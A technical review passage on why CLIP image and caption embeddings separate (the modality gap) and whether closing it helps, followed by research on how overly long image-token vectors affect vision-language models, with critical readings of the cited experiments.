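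The trained model has roughly this structure. *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* found that captions and images form two concentric rings around the origin, with the captions on the inside. The study also retrieved the closest text at each step along a path from an image's embedding to the origin. For example, it retrieved the word "day" for many photographs taken in daylight. The order of the rings is weak evidence that distance from the origin measures specificity, because the loss pushes each caption closer to the origin than its image. A better test is whether detailed captions are farther out than vague ones, which the retrieval examples address only informally.

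*HYPE* (2024) used MERU's cones to filter training data. It scored how specific each caption was by averaging MERU's second loss between that caption and a sample of images, and scored each image the same way against a sample of captions. A vague caption has a wide cone that contains many unrelated images, so its average loss is low, and the filter can remove it even when it matches its own image well.

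## Why image and text embeddings separate, and whether closing the gap helps

Matching images and captions don't end up close together in CLIP, even though InfoNCE training raises their similarity relative to the alternatives. A modality gap of 0.82 separates the average image embedding from the average caption embedding. Besides Levi and Gilboa's conformity argument, researchers have attributed this gap to the starting weights, mismatched training pairs, the temperature, poorly spread embeddings, and captions that leave out most of what a picture shows. They have tested these explanations mostly by training models with one factor changed. Whether closing the gap improves a model depends on the method and the task.

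### The starting weights

Liang and colleagues found a gap before any training. An encoder with random weights already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, which is called the cone effect. The average cosine similarity between pairs of inputs was 0.99 in a random ResNet (an image network), 0.72 in a random image transformer, and 0.67 in a random text transformer. Training widens the cones, but the averages in trained encoders were still around 0.5.

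Random noise also produced cones, so the effect doesn't require real photographs or sentences. The nonlinear functions between layers contribute heavily to it. Stacks of linear random layers showed little cone effect, while two random layers with a sigmoid function gave random inputs an average cosine of 0.99. Liang and colleagues also proved that a wide random layer with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, very probably raises the cosine between two vectors that are not already close in direction.

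Each new set of random weights gives a different cone, so the two separately initialised encoders in a dual encoder place images and captions apart from the start. To test the effect of this initial gap, Liang and colleagues trained two kinds of CLIP model on MSCOCO at a temperature of 0.01. The first kind started with ordinary random weights and a gap of 1.19, which grew to 1.30. For the second, they used an orthogonal matrix to move the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the starting gap to 0.04. Training widened it to 0.75. The starting weights therefore affect the size of the final gap, but training produces a gap even when the embeddings start almost together.

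### Why a low temperature allows a gap

The InfoNCE loss depends only on differences between similarities. If every image-caption similarity in a batch falls by the same amount, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor and the loss doesn't change. Images can therefore be far from all captions, including their own, without increasing the loss.

The temperature τ sets how large the differences need to be. With the similarities used earlier to illustrate temperature, 0.30 for the right caption and 0.25 for the only wrong one, the probability of the right caption is

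$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(0.30-0.25)/\tau\big)}$$

which is 0.993 at τ = 0.01 and 0.525 at τ = 0.5. At the low temperature the model has almost nothing left to gain, although the image is still 73 degrees away from its caption. At τ = 0.5, a probability of 0.993 would require a difference of about 2.5, and cosines can differ by at most 2. The loss therefore keeps pulling the true pair together and pushing the wrong one apart.

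A large batch changes this only slightly. With CLIP's batch of 32,768 and τ = 0.01, if the wrong captions are all equally similar to the image, the correct caption gets a probability of 0.993 when its cosine similarity is about 0.15 higher than theirs.

This shows why a gap can persist, but not why training would open one. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, proposed a reason that relies on matches the model can't get right. Let a_ij be the similarity of image i and caption j. At a very low temperature, the loss for an image is approximately

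$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

This penalty is zero when the right caption ranks first. Otherwise, the model can reduce it by moving all the similarities closer to their average, without correcting the ranking.

Suppose ten images each have one right and one wrong caption. The right caption's similarity to the image is 0.10 higher than the wrong caption's for nine images and 0.10 lower for the tenth. Shrinking all ten differences to 0.02 lowers the total loss from 10.0 to 3.3 at τ = 0.01, because the one error accounted for nearly all of the loss. At τ = 0.5, the same change raises the loss from 6.2 to 6.8. If the captions formed a tight cluster some distance from the images, the similarities would fall in a narrow range below 1. Other arrangements could also produce such similarities, so the argument does not prove that training must end in a gap.

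Liang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They shifted CLIP's image embeddings x and caption embeddings y towards each other along the gap vector Δ, the difference between the two averages:

$$x' = \mathrm{Normalize}(x - \lambda\Delta), \qquad y' = \mathrm{Normalize}(y + \lambda\Delta)$$

At a temperature (τ) of 0.01, CLIP's loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82. When the loss was recalculated at higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered it. In a simulation of six image-caption pairs on a three-dimensional sphere, closing the gap at low temperature raised the loss if two of the images were each closer to the other's caption than to their own. This effect disappeared once those two pairs were matched correctly.

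Like Levi and Gilboa's test of the offset, the shift experiment uses a model that is already trained, so it can't show where the gap came from. Fine-tuning is a better test of that. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures from 0.01 to 1, and the final gap was smaller at each higher temperature. At temperatures of 0.1 and above, the gap was small or absent.

### Two encoders for the same pictures

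Two encoders can separate even when both are trained on the same pictures, so a difference between pictures and language isn't necessary for a gap to form. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and gave both encoders identical copies of 2,048 MSCOCO photographs. They also transformed the second encoder's output so that the two sets of embeddings overlapped at the start. After 1,200 passes through the data, the loss had reached zero and a linear classifier could identify which encoder an embedding came from with 100% accuracy, up from 50% before training.

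Fahim and colleagues concluded that the loss itself creates the gap, which they prefer to call a "contrastive gap". But the centres of the two groups of embeddings were only 0.06 apart, so the experiment didn't reproduce a gap of CLIP's size. It does show that two encoders can remain distinguishable even when their data doesn't differ.

Mager and colleagues trained two small transformer encoders on handwritten digits. Both started with the same weights, so they initially produced identical embeddings for the same input. During training, each encoder received its own randomly rotated, cropped and noisy version of a digit, and the researchers used the InfoNCE loss to train the encoders to match the two versions. The researchers repeated the training at 14 fixed temperatures from 0.01 to 1.

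At τ = 0.01 the centres ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear probe identified which encoder produced an embedding with 100% accuracy. The distance fell steadily to 0.07 at τ = 0.09 and stayed near that value at higher τ, while the probe's accuracy dropped to roughly 50%, or chance. So a large gap can appear without captions and without different starting weights. However, the two versions of a digit differed through random cropping and noise, which can make some pairs hard to match, and the squeezing argument depends on such pairs.

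### Alignment and uniformity

Fahim and colleagues explained the gap as a failure to use the whole sphere. They relied on two measures that Wang and Isola had introduced in 2020 for image-only models. Alignment is the average squared distance between matching embeddings, and uniformity measures how evenly a group of embeddings covers the sphere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-y_i\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\Big(\underset{j \neq k}{\mathrm{average}}\; e^{-2\|x_j-x_k\|^2}\Big)$$

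Lower scores are better for both alignment and uniformity. Alignment is 0 when every image embedding coincides with its caption's embedding. Uniformity is 0 when all the embeddings are at one point, and about −4 when they spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, because two random directions are nearly perpendicular there and their squared distance is about 2. The uniformity formula compares images with images or captions with captions. CLIP's loss has no such term, since it pushes images away only from wrong captions.

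Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned a 128-dimensional CLIP on MSCOCO with the ordinary loss and measured a uniformity of −2.02, which means the embeddings used only part of the sphere. They argued that having many dimensions makes this worse. The gap closed completely in a three-dimensional CLIP trained on 1,000 pairs, and it was 0.10, 0.31 and 0.66 in fine-tuned versions with 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. But when Liang and colleagues trained models from scratch on about three million captioned images, the gap was between 0.34 and 0.35 at 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions. The trend in the fine-tuned models may therefore come from their set-up, in which a new, randomly initialised final layer was trained only on MSCOCO.

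### Captions that leave things out

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) attributed the gap to an imbalance of information between images and captions. A photograph contains far more detail than its caption mentions, and the image encoder gets no information about which details the caption will include. This limits how similar the embeddings of a matching pair can become. Beyond that limit, the model can lower the loss only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Because the loss compares images only with captions, this drives the image embeddings away from the text embeddings.

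To test this, Schrodi and colleagues built a dataset of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They kept the images the same but varied the captions. A full caption listed everything, as in "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue", while a sparse one named only the digit and some of the attributes. Captions with more attributes led to a smaller gap and a more accurate model. With full captions, training closed even a large starting gap. They then trained CLIP models on 12 million web images, removing half or three quarters of each caption. The gap was again larger when captions contained less.

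A further experiment suggests that the gap may be linked to how such a model expresses uncertainty. A sparse caption fits many images, so a well-calibrated model should spread its probability over several candidates. It can do this by raising the temperature, which affects every pair equally, or by moving embeddings, which can affect some pairs more than others. Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on captions cut to a quarter. The gap grew much more when they froze the temperature than when they let the model adjust the temperature, although both versions reached a similar level of uncertainty. They do not claim that the gap itself causes the uncertainty, because it may only accompany the changes in the embeddings that do.

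Shortening captions also makes them more alike, so more captions from other images fit a given image. The experiments therefore can't fully separate the effect of missing information from that of the mismatched pairs in Liang and colleagues' simulation.

### What the loss favours in an ideal model

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, calculated which arrangement of embeddings minimises the InfoNCE loss for an unlimited number of pairs compared all at once. If the encoders can place embeddings anywhere, the best arrangement puts every image at the same point as its caption and spreads the pairs evenly over the sphere. This arrangement has no gap, and it is the best one at any temperature.

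They next restricted each group to a cone, using a distribution whose density at a direction z is proportional to exp(κ c·z), where c is the centre of the cone and a larger κ makes the cone narrower. With the widths fixed, the loss for a pair at the two centres is lowest when the centres coincide. Narrow cones alone therefore do not keep a gap open in an ideal model.

A gap remains if images and captions occupy different flat subspaces. In three dimensions, the images would lie on one circle around the sphere and the captions on another, tilted circle. The circles share only two points, so most images can't coincide with their captions. Yi and colleagues proved that the gap then shrinks to the smallest angle that the two subspaces are allowed to have. CLIP ViT-B/32's embeddings leave some dimensions almost unused, and Yi and colleagues call this dimension collapse the true origin of the gap.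 Their theorem assumes that images and captions occupy different subspaces and does not explain why training would confine them that way.

These explanations conflict less than the papers suggest. Training does not favour a large gap when the model can match every pair perfectly, according to Yi and colleagues' first theorem and Schrodi and colleagues' full-caption experiment. A low temperature combined with matches the model can't get right favours a gap, and both sparse captions and wrongly paired data produce such matches. Fahim and colleagues' experiment with identical photographs is an exception, but the centres of its two sets of embeddings were barely apart. None of these studies varied temperature, caption content and starting weights together at CLIP's scale, so we don't know how much each contributes to CLIP's gap of 0.82.

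### Shifting embeddings after training

Comparisons of existing models are weak evidence about whether the gap is harmful. Schrodi and colleagues examined 98 dual encoders and found that those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better. Larger models trained on more data also perform better, and among models trained on large datasets, model size had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with performance. After controlling for factors like this, they found that models with smaller gaps tended to perform better, but this correlation doesn't show that the smaller gaps caused the better performance.

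Liang and colleagues changed the gap directly by moving the embeddings of a trained CLIP ViT-B/16 model. The best gap was larger than the original on three tasks and smaller on two. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 with a larger gap, and from 54.1% to 56.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, with a smaller one. The higher accuracies are the best results from many gap sizes, so some improvement would appear by selection alone.

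They also used CLIP ViT-B/32 to label nearly 11,000 portraits. The possible labels included descriptions of race and gender, four animal labels and three crime-related ones such as "thief". Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for every racial group, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces. Overall accuracy fell from 58.2% to 57.4%. Nearly closing the gap instead raised the share of offensive labels for Middle Eastern faces to 16.9%, almost all of them crime-related. Widening it further, to 1.29, led CLIP to give animal labels to about 40% of Black and white faces. Changing the gap affects which labels CLIP chooses, but there is no sign that it helps CLIP recognise people better.

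Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, showed why such shifts have mixed effects. In frozen CLIP models and SigLIP, a similar dual encoder from Google, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding. They compared four ways of removing the gap, and the table gives the average changes. Retrieval is measured by mean recall (how often the right item is in the top 1, 5 or 10), and mixed search by NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant items rank near the top.

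| Change to the embeddings | Zero-shot accuracy | Image-caption retrieval | Search over images and captions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset along the gap direction | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete each vector's coordinate along it | −2.13 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the coordinate, then normalise again | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract the full average of each group, then normalise again | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

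Classification shows the problem most clearly. Let v be the gap direction and b the average image coordinate along it. Subtracting this offset from an image x changes its score for the class caption t to

$$(x - b\,v)\cdot t = x \cdot t - b\,(v \cdot t)$$

Class captions have different coordinates along v, so subtracting the offset changes their scores by different amounts and can change the ranking. With b = 0.4 and two captions at −0.40 and −0.45, it adds 0.16 to one score and 0.18 to the other, whatever the image shows. In Sharma and Saxena's tests, subtracting the offset changed 27% of all predictions. It turned 7.8% of them from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right.

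Normalising again after deleting the coordinate adds another distortion, because the deletion shortens some vectors more than others. Captions with values of −0.4 and −0.5 on that coordinate would have lengths of 0.92 and 0.87 after the deletion, so normalising scales up the second about 6% more than the first. Correcting for this effect recovered 95% of the lost retrieval performance.

Mixed search, where images and captions are in the same collection, is the one task that the original gap plainly harms. A caption used as a query is closer to nearly every other caption than to its own image. Sharma and Saxena counted only the matching item from the other modality as relevant, and the unmodified models scored 0.0002. Deleting the gap direction raised the score to 0.216, while deleting random directions had no effect.

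Shifting an entire group by one vector also can't repair differences in how the two groups are arranged, because it can't correct each class's neighbours separately. Schrodi and colleagues ranked the neighbours of each class in CIFAR-100, once by average image embedding and once by text embedding. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed ones, the difference was about 0.50 for both CLIP and SigLIP, which is what unrelated rankings would give. This measure weights disagreements about distant and close classes equally, so it may understate how much structure the two groups share.

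### Changing the training

Training can rearrange individual embeddings while it closes the gap. Fahim and colleagues added alignment and uniformity terms to CLIP's loss and fine-tuned their 128-dimensional model on MSCOCO. With the full set of terms, including one that spreads images away from other images' captions, the gap fell from 0.66 to 0.14. Retrieval barely changed: the right caption ranked first for 27% of images, compared with 28%. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 42% to 49% on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, and from 13% to 15% on ImageNet. The ImageNet scores are low because the model lost most of CLIP's ability when it received a new final layer, so the gains may not apply to an intact CLIP. The extra terms also changed uniformity, so either that change or the smaller gap could have caused the gains.

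Mager and colleagues instead changed which embeddings are compared. Their loss, xNCE, swaps the image and caption embeddings of some pairs in the batch before computing the usual table of similarities. Each true pair stays on the diagonal, but the wrong partners for an image now include other images, and those for a caption include other captions.

This raises the loss when there is a gap. Suppose two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other, but each has only 0.3 with its own caption. Ordinary InfoNCE never compares the photographs with each other. Under xNCE at τ = 0.02, the other photograph gets e^10, or about 22,000, times the probability of the right caption. On the digits at τ = 0.01, xNCE reduced the distance between the centres from 0.75 to 0.09, but it also lowered the accuracy of a linear probe for the digit itself from 92.2% to 88.1%.

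For the test with real captions, Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on MSCOCO, then measured zero-shot accuracy on other datasets. The last column shows the average precision of a linear probe that detects 80 kinds of object from the image embedding.

| Fine-tuning loss | Gap | Right caption first | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Object probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, τ learned from 0.01 | 0.88 | 75.8% | 56.9% | 51.9% | 18.2 |
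| InfoNCE, τ raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 32.1% | 15.5% | 70.5 |
| InfoNCE with Fahim and colleagues' terms | 0.12 | 76.3% | 50.7% | 43.6% | 60.0 |
| xNCE, 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 61.1% | 54.0% | 17.9 |
| xNCE, 5% swapped | 0.08 | 75.7% | 57.4% | 50.7% | 23.3 |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 55.2% | 46.3% | 28.9 |

Swapping 1% of the pairs, about five in a batch of 576, removed most of the gap and left retrieval unchanged, so the gap was not limiting retrieval on MSCOCO. Raising the temperature closed the gap further but lowered retrieval accuracy by 26 points (the paper's text gives about 15, which doesn't match its results). The higher temperature also produced the best object probe and the worst zero-shot accuracy, so embeddings that make objects easy for a classifier to identify may be poor for comparing images with captions.

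The size of the gap does not predict zero-shot accuracy either. xNCE with 1% swapped and InfoNCE with the extra terms had the same gap, but their ImageNet scores differed by more than 10 points. Within xNCE, more swapping gave a smaller gap and a lower ImageNet score.

Mager and colleagues report that xNCE improves zero-shot classification on all four of their benchmarks, compared with CLIP fine-tuned on MSCOCO with InfoNCE. They give no results for CLIP without fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues measured the same CLIP version without fine-tuning at 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 66.6% on CIFAR-100, while the best xNCE model scored 87.6% and 61.1%. On these two datasets, fine-tuning with xNCE appears to reduce CLIP's accuracy, but by less than fine-tuning with InfoNCE does. The temperature may explain part of the difference between the two methods, because xNCE started from 0.02, chosen after trying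 several values, and InfoNCE started from 0.01.

Evidence conflicts on which tasks benefit from closing the gap. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), a paper on Vietnamese image search, summarises a study of training dynamics in which closing the gap mainly helped retrieval, while zero-shot accuracy depended more on uniformity. Mager and colleagues started from weights already trained with InfoNCE, and they list training with xNCE from scratch as future work. That experiment would show more directly whether a model that never develops a large gap learns better embeddings.

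## Effects of mismatched vector lengths inside the language model

CLIP discards the length of its embeddings before it compares them, but a VLM passes image vectors to its language model at whatever length the projector produces. In LLaVA-1.5, the image token vectors are on average about 37 times as long as the text token vectors. Two research groups argue that this mismatch hurts VLM performance. Both retrained models with shorter image vectors and most scores improved, but the groups disagree about why.

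### An earlier result with learned prompts

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nemesis*, tested how the length of the input vectors to CLIP's text encoder affects accuracy. They used soft prompts, which replace the words around a class name ("This is a photo of") with vectors learned from a few labelled images per class, while the rest of CLIP stays frozen. After training prompts on 11 datasets, they altered one prompt vector at a time, either multiplying it by a factor or replacing it with random numbers. Shortening the vector at certain positions sometimes raised accuracy, and lengthening it often lowered accuracy. They named this the Low-Norm Effect. It was more common on ImageNet and on pet and food datasets than on a flower dataset, and more common when the prompts were trained on fewer images.

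Fu and colleagues then added a penalty on the average length of the prompt vectors to the training loss. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 2.06 points with one training image per class, 3.84 points with two and 0.38 points with sixteen. A second version penalized only positions where a trial shortening of the vector had just made the model classify more of the batch correctly. With sixteen images per class, this version did slightly better than the uniform penalty on ImageNet, but the uniform penalty transferred better to sketches of the same classes, where a strong setting raised accuracy from 32.64% to 34.34%.

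The proposed explanation is tentative. On a dataset of car photographs, the prompt vectors grew longer during training and then levelled off, while test accuracy declined, so shortening a vector might return the prompt to an earlier, more accurate state. Penalising length is also a standard way to limit overfitting, which would explain why the gains were largest with little data. The Low-Norm Effect may have more to do with learning from a few images than with how a transformer handles long vectors.

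### The size of the mismatch

In *The Unseen Bias*, Li and colleagues measured vector lengths in four VLMs on 1,000 samples from three benchmarks. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their averages.

| Model | Image vectors before the projector | Image tokens after the projector | Text tokens | Ratio of image to text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
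| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 138 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

The image encoders produce long vectors because their running sums grow with depth, and nothing in their training ties the result to the scale of a language model's word vectors. All of these projectors except LLaVA-1.5's contain a normalisation layer, but a later matrix in the projector can lengthen the vectors again. Qwen2.5-VL has the largest mismatch of the four even though its projector includes a normalisation layer.

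The lengths also vary widely around these averages. In LLaVA-1.5 the standard deviation of the image-token lengths is 45.6, larger than the mean, so a minority of tokens must be far longer than 40. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found lengths from about 10 to 1,000 in the same model on MSCOCO images.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that language models adapt to the mismatch. The average length of word vectors in Qwen2.5 grew from 0.80 to 0.90 during image training, and they interpret this as the model compensating. But in the older Qwen2 the average fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68. In both families, the two special tokens that mark the start and end of an image changed most clearly. In Qwen2-VL they reached lengths of 2.46 and 2.33, while no other token exceeded about 1.0. The mismatch could have lengthened these markers, since they sit beside every image, but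 the growth could also come from the new function they gained in image training.

### Why a long vector turns slowly

In a Pre-Norm model, the same update turns a long hidden state less than a short one. To calculate the difference, suppose a hidden state h receives an update of length C at an angle φ to h. The update has a part along h, of length C cos φ, which changes only the length of h, and a part at right angles to h, of length C sin φ. The new vector extends ‖h‖ + C cos φ in the old direction and C sin φ sideways, so it has turned by an angle θ with

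$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\varphi}{\|h\| + C\cos\varphi}$$

An update of length 1 at a right angle to a token's vector h turns it by an angle whose tangent is 1/‖h‖. A text token of length 1 turns 45 degrees, and an image token of length 40 turns 1.4 degrees. After 32 such updates, all at right angles to each other, the text token has turned 80 degrees and the image token 8 degrees. Li and colleagues call this slow turning "representational inertia".

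In a real model, the size of the difference depends on the length of the updates. An update of length 10 would turn the text token 84 degrees and the image token 14. Text tokens also turn less with each update as their running sums grow. After those 32 updates of length 1, the next one would turn the text token by only about 10 degrees.

The formula assumes that within a layer every token receives an update of the same length and at the same angle to its hidden state. Pre-Norm makes equal update lengths plausible because it removes differences in input length before each block. But the input's direction still affects the block's output, so the block could learn to produce larger updates for image tokens than for text tokens.

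To check the prediction, Li and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each token's hidden states in consecutive layers. Image tokens changed direction less than text tokens in all four models, and the difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL than in the two models with shorter image token vectors. This agrees with the formula, but the four models also differ in data, size and image encoder, so comparing them can't tell us much about the cause. The result also doesn't show that changing direction less is harmful, because image tokens that already contain what the language model needs may not need to change much.

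The argument for harm adds one more assumption, that the sideways part of each update points in a random direction. Random turns then cancel out on average, except that each one shrinks the part of the vector that remains in the old direction. If Θ is the angle between an image token and a text token, the expected cosine after one layer is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\Theta'] = \cos\theta_{\text{image}}\,\cos\theta_{\text{text}}\,\cos\Theta$$

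Li and colleagues proved that for a fixed product of tan θ_image and tan θ_text, similarity decreases least when the two angles are equal. They conclude that mismatched vector lengths make related image and text tokens lose similarity faster, which weakens the attention between them.

Their remedy, however, changes that product, because it shortens the image tokens to the length of the text tokens and leaves the text tokens alone. With updates of length 1, the factor in the formula is cos 1.4° × cos 45°, or 0.71, before the remedy and cos 45° × cos 45°, or 0.50, after it. According to the formula, then, the remedy should make similarity decay faster. This problem comes from the assumption of random directions, under which any turning destroys similarity and the best image token is one that never moves. In a trained model, attention can turn a text token towards relevant image content. The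 proof that a mismatch weakens attention depends on the assumption of random directions, though the formula for a single turn doesn't.

### Retraining with shorter image tokens

Li and colleagues correct the mismatch by inserting a LayerNorm directly after the projector. Before applying its learned gains, a LayerNorm gives every vector of D entries a length of √D, so starting all the gains at T/√D gives every image token an initial length of T. They set T to the average length of the language model's word vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, T is 1.09 and D is 3,072, so the gains start at about 0.02, compared with about 0.013 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

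Small gains can weaken training. Gradients from the loss pass back through the same LayerNorm on their way to the projector and the image encoder. The LayerNorm multiplies them by the gains, so in the Qwen model they would arrive about 75 times weaker. Li and colleagues compensate by dividing these gradients by the average gain, leaving the forward calculation unchanged. The problem may be smaller than this suggests, because the first block of the language model rescales its input, and a given change to a vector affects the rescaled copy more when the vector is shorter. This cancels the weakening for the first block, but not fully for later blocks, because updates from earlier blocks have already made the vector longer.

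They trained models from scratch in LLaVA-1.5's two stages, with a SigLIP image encoder and each of the two language models. The table shows accuracy on five image benchmarks. MMBench and MM-Star contain general multiple-choice questions about pictures, while SEED-Bench-2-Plus and OCRBench test models on images that contain text.

| Model | MMBench | MM-Star | POPE | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | OCRBench |
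|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 71.39 | 37.72 | 88.14 | 42.86 | 40.70 |
| Llama, shortened | 72.16 | 41.19 | 88.88 | 47.26 | 45.60 |
| Llama, shortened with compensation | 71.82 | 41.24 | 88.26 | 45.56 | 44.10 |
| Qwen, original | 76.80 | 50.34 | 87.51 | 56.65 | 47.00 |
| Qwen, shortened | 75.60 | 48.08 | 87.83 | 59.51 | 47.60 |
| Qwen, shortened with compensation | 77.66 | 50.58 | 87.87 | 58.27 | 49.40 |

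With Llama, shortening helped on every benchmark. The average over these five and four others rose from 59.01 to 62.04, and adding the compensation reduced it to 61.27. With Qwen, shortening alone raised some scores and lowered others, with little net change over the five benchmarks. With compensation, all five improved, by 1.1 points on average. Li and colleagues trained every model with the same single random seed, and most of the differences for Qwen are small enough that chance could explain them.

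The largest gain was on MMLU, a text-only set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, where accuracy with Llama rose from 45.19% to 53.21%. Slow image tokens cannot affect a test that has no images, so this gain must come from how image training changed the language model's weights. Meta's own evaluation of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave about 63%, though its test set-up may differ. Image training therefore seems to have damaged the text ability of both models, but less in the one with shorter image tokens. That would be a real benefit, though different from the one the theory describes. It was also uneven, because accuracy on HellaSwag, a text test about choosing the likely continuation of a passage, rose by only 0.05 points.

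Besides shortening vectors, a LayerNorm subtracts each vector's mean and makes all image tokens about equally long, which removes the outliers. A model with the same LayerNorm but long image tokens would show how much of the improvement comes from shortness. Li and colleagues trained such a model through the first stage, with the LayerNorm's gain parameters starting at their usual value of 1, which gives each token a length of about 55. They report the learned gain values but no benchmark scores.

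They used this model to argue that the starting value is critical. Its gains started at 1 and still averaged 0.96 after the first stage, which they interpret as a failure to start learning, while the gains that started near 0.02 had reached 0.04. The second change is smaller in absolute terms but more informative, because the doubling means that training made the image tokens about twice as long as the text tokens. Li and colleagues also saw the image tokens' turning slow down and then stabilise during this stage, and they suggest that exactly equal rates may not be optimal.

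### A possible counterexample

Li and colleagues also tested Ovis 2.5, which forms image tokens differently. It has a learned table of visual entries, similar to a vocabulary. For each patch, the model calculates a probability for every entry and uses the probability-weighted average of the entries as the image token. The entries have an average length of 64.00, compared with 1.38 for the word vectors, yet image and text tokens turned at nearly the same rate. Li and colleagues suggest that this way of forming image tokens may prevent the lag.

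But the average length of 64.00 describes the entries in the table, and the language model receives mixtures of them. The entries also look random. Their lengths have a standard deviation of 0.71. Vectors of 4,096 independent standard normal values, a common starting point for such a table, have the same average length and standard deviation. Qwen3-8B's word vectors have 4,096 values, and Ovis 2.5's match their average length, which suggests that Ovis 2.5 uses vectors of the same size. The measurement may therefore reflect little more than how the developers initialised the table.

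Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so averaging n of them equally gives a vector of length about 64/√n. Mixing 100 entries would give an image token of length 6.4, and mixing 1,000 would give one of length 2. If most patches mix many entries, Ovis 2.5 has no large mismatch and the formula correctly predicts no lag. If most patches rely on one entry, the image tokens are about 46 times as long as the text tokens. They could then turn at the same rate only if their updates were also about 46 times as long, which would contradict the assumption of equal updates. Measuring the lengths of the mixed tokens would show which case holds.

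### Do long image tokens drown out position?

Qi and colleagues explain the harm differently. Their starting point was that VLMs often recognise two objects but get their relative positions wrong. To test how much LLaVA-1.5-7B relies on the order of its image tokens, they shuffled the tokens before passing them to the language model. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.35% on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, and from 61.36% to 58.62% on GQA, whose questions often concern relations between objects. It fell by only 0.33 points on CV-Bench 2D, which tests spatial understanding directly.

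Qi and colleagues also retrained the model with fewer image tokens, made by averaging neighbouring ones. Even with a single token in place of 576, the largest drop on GQA, CV-Bench 2D and POPE was 8.5%. They acknowledge that this could mean either that the model ignores spatial detail or that the benchmarks rarely require it. The shuffling test is similarly ambiguous. CLIP's image encoder receives each patch's position and can include it in the patch's vector, so a shuffled token may still contain information about its original place.

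Their explanation involves rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Vicuna and many other language models use to represent word order. In attention, each position has a query vector q, which it compares with the key vectors k of earlier positions. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score for a pair depends on how far apart the two positions are:

$$s = \frac{\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\phi}{\sqrt{d}}$$

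Here φ is the angle between the two vectors after rotation and d is the number of entries in each. Qi and colleagues assume that long image tokens produce long keys, and therefore very large scores. Training would then have to keep attention on image tokens low for the output to stay coherent. Rotation changes an attention weight in proportion to the weight itself, so with little attention on the image, the positions of its tokens would hardly matter.

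Li and colleagues object that Pre-Norm rules out the first step. The model calculates queries and keys from the rescaled copy of each hidden state, so an image token of length 40 doesn't produce a key 40 times as long as a text token's. They are right about LLaVA-1.5. The last step still holds mathematically, because low attention to the image, whatever caused it, would reduce the influence of position. But token length doesn't explain the low attention in the way Qi and colleagues propose.

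Their remedy resembles Li and colleagues'. They rescaled the image tokens to the typical length of text tokens, which they measured as 0.83, and retrained LLaVA-1.5 on its original data. A second version also used vectors from layers 12, 16 and 20 of the image encoder, which contain more local detail than the last layer. They tested both versions on 3,000 questions about 500 artificial images of coloured shapes, so a model can't guess an object's position from what the object is. The table gives one average for their three categories of question about absolute position ("What color is at the bottom of the image?") and another for their three about relative position ("Is the circle below the square?").

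| Model | Absolute position | Relative position | All questions | CV-Bench 2D | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.3% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| Rescaled image tokens | 79.6% | 39.0% | 59.3% | 59.9% | 62.0% |
| Rescaled, with earlier layers | 83.4% | 46.2% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 62.5% |

Rescaling alone added 2.7 points on the artificial images, and the earlier layers added another 5.5. More than half of the rescaling gain came from questions that identified an object's absolute position by colour, while accuracy on relative positions of shapes fell from 34.4% to 32.8%. Qi and colleagues didn't train a version with the earlier layers and the original token lengths, so the earlier layers might have helped just as much without rescaling.

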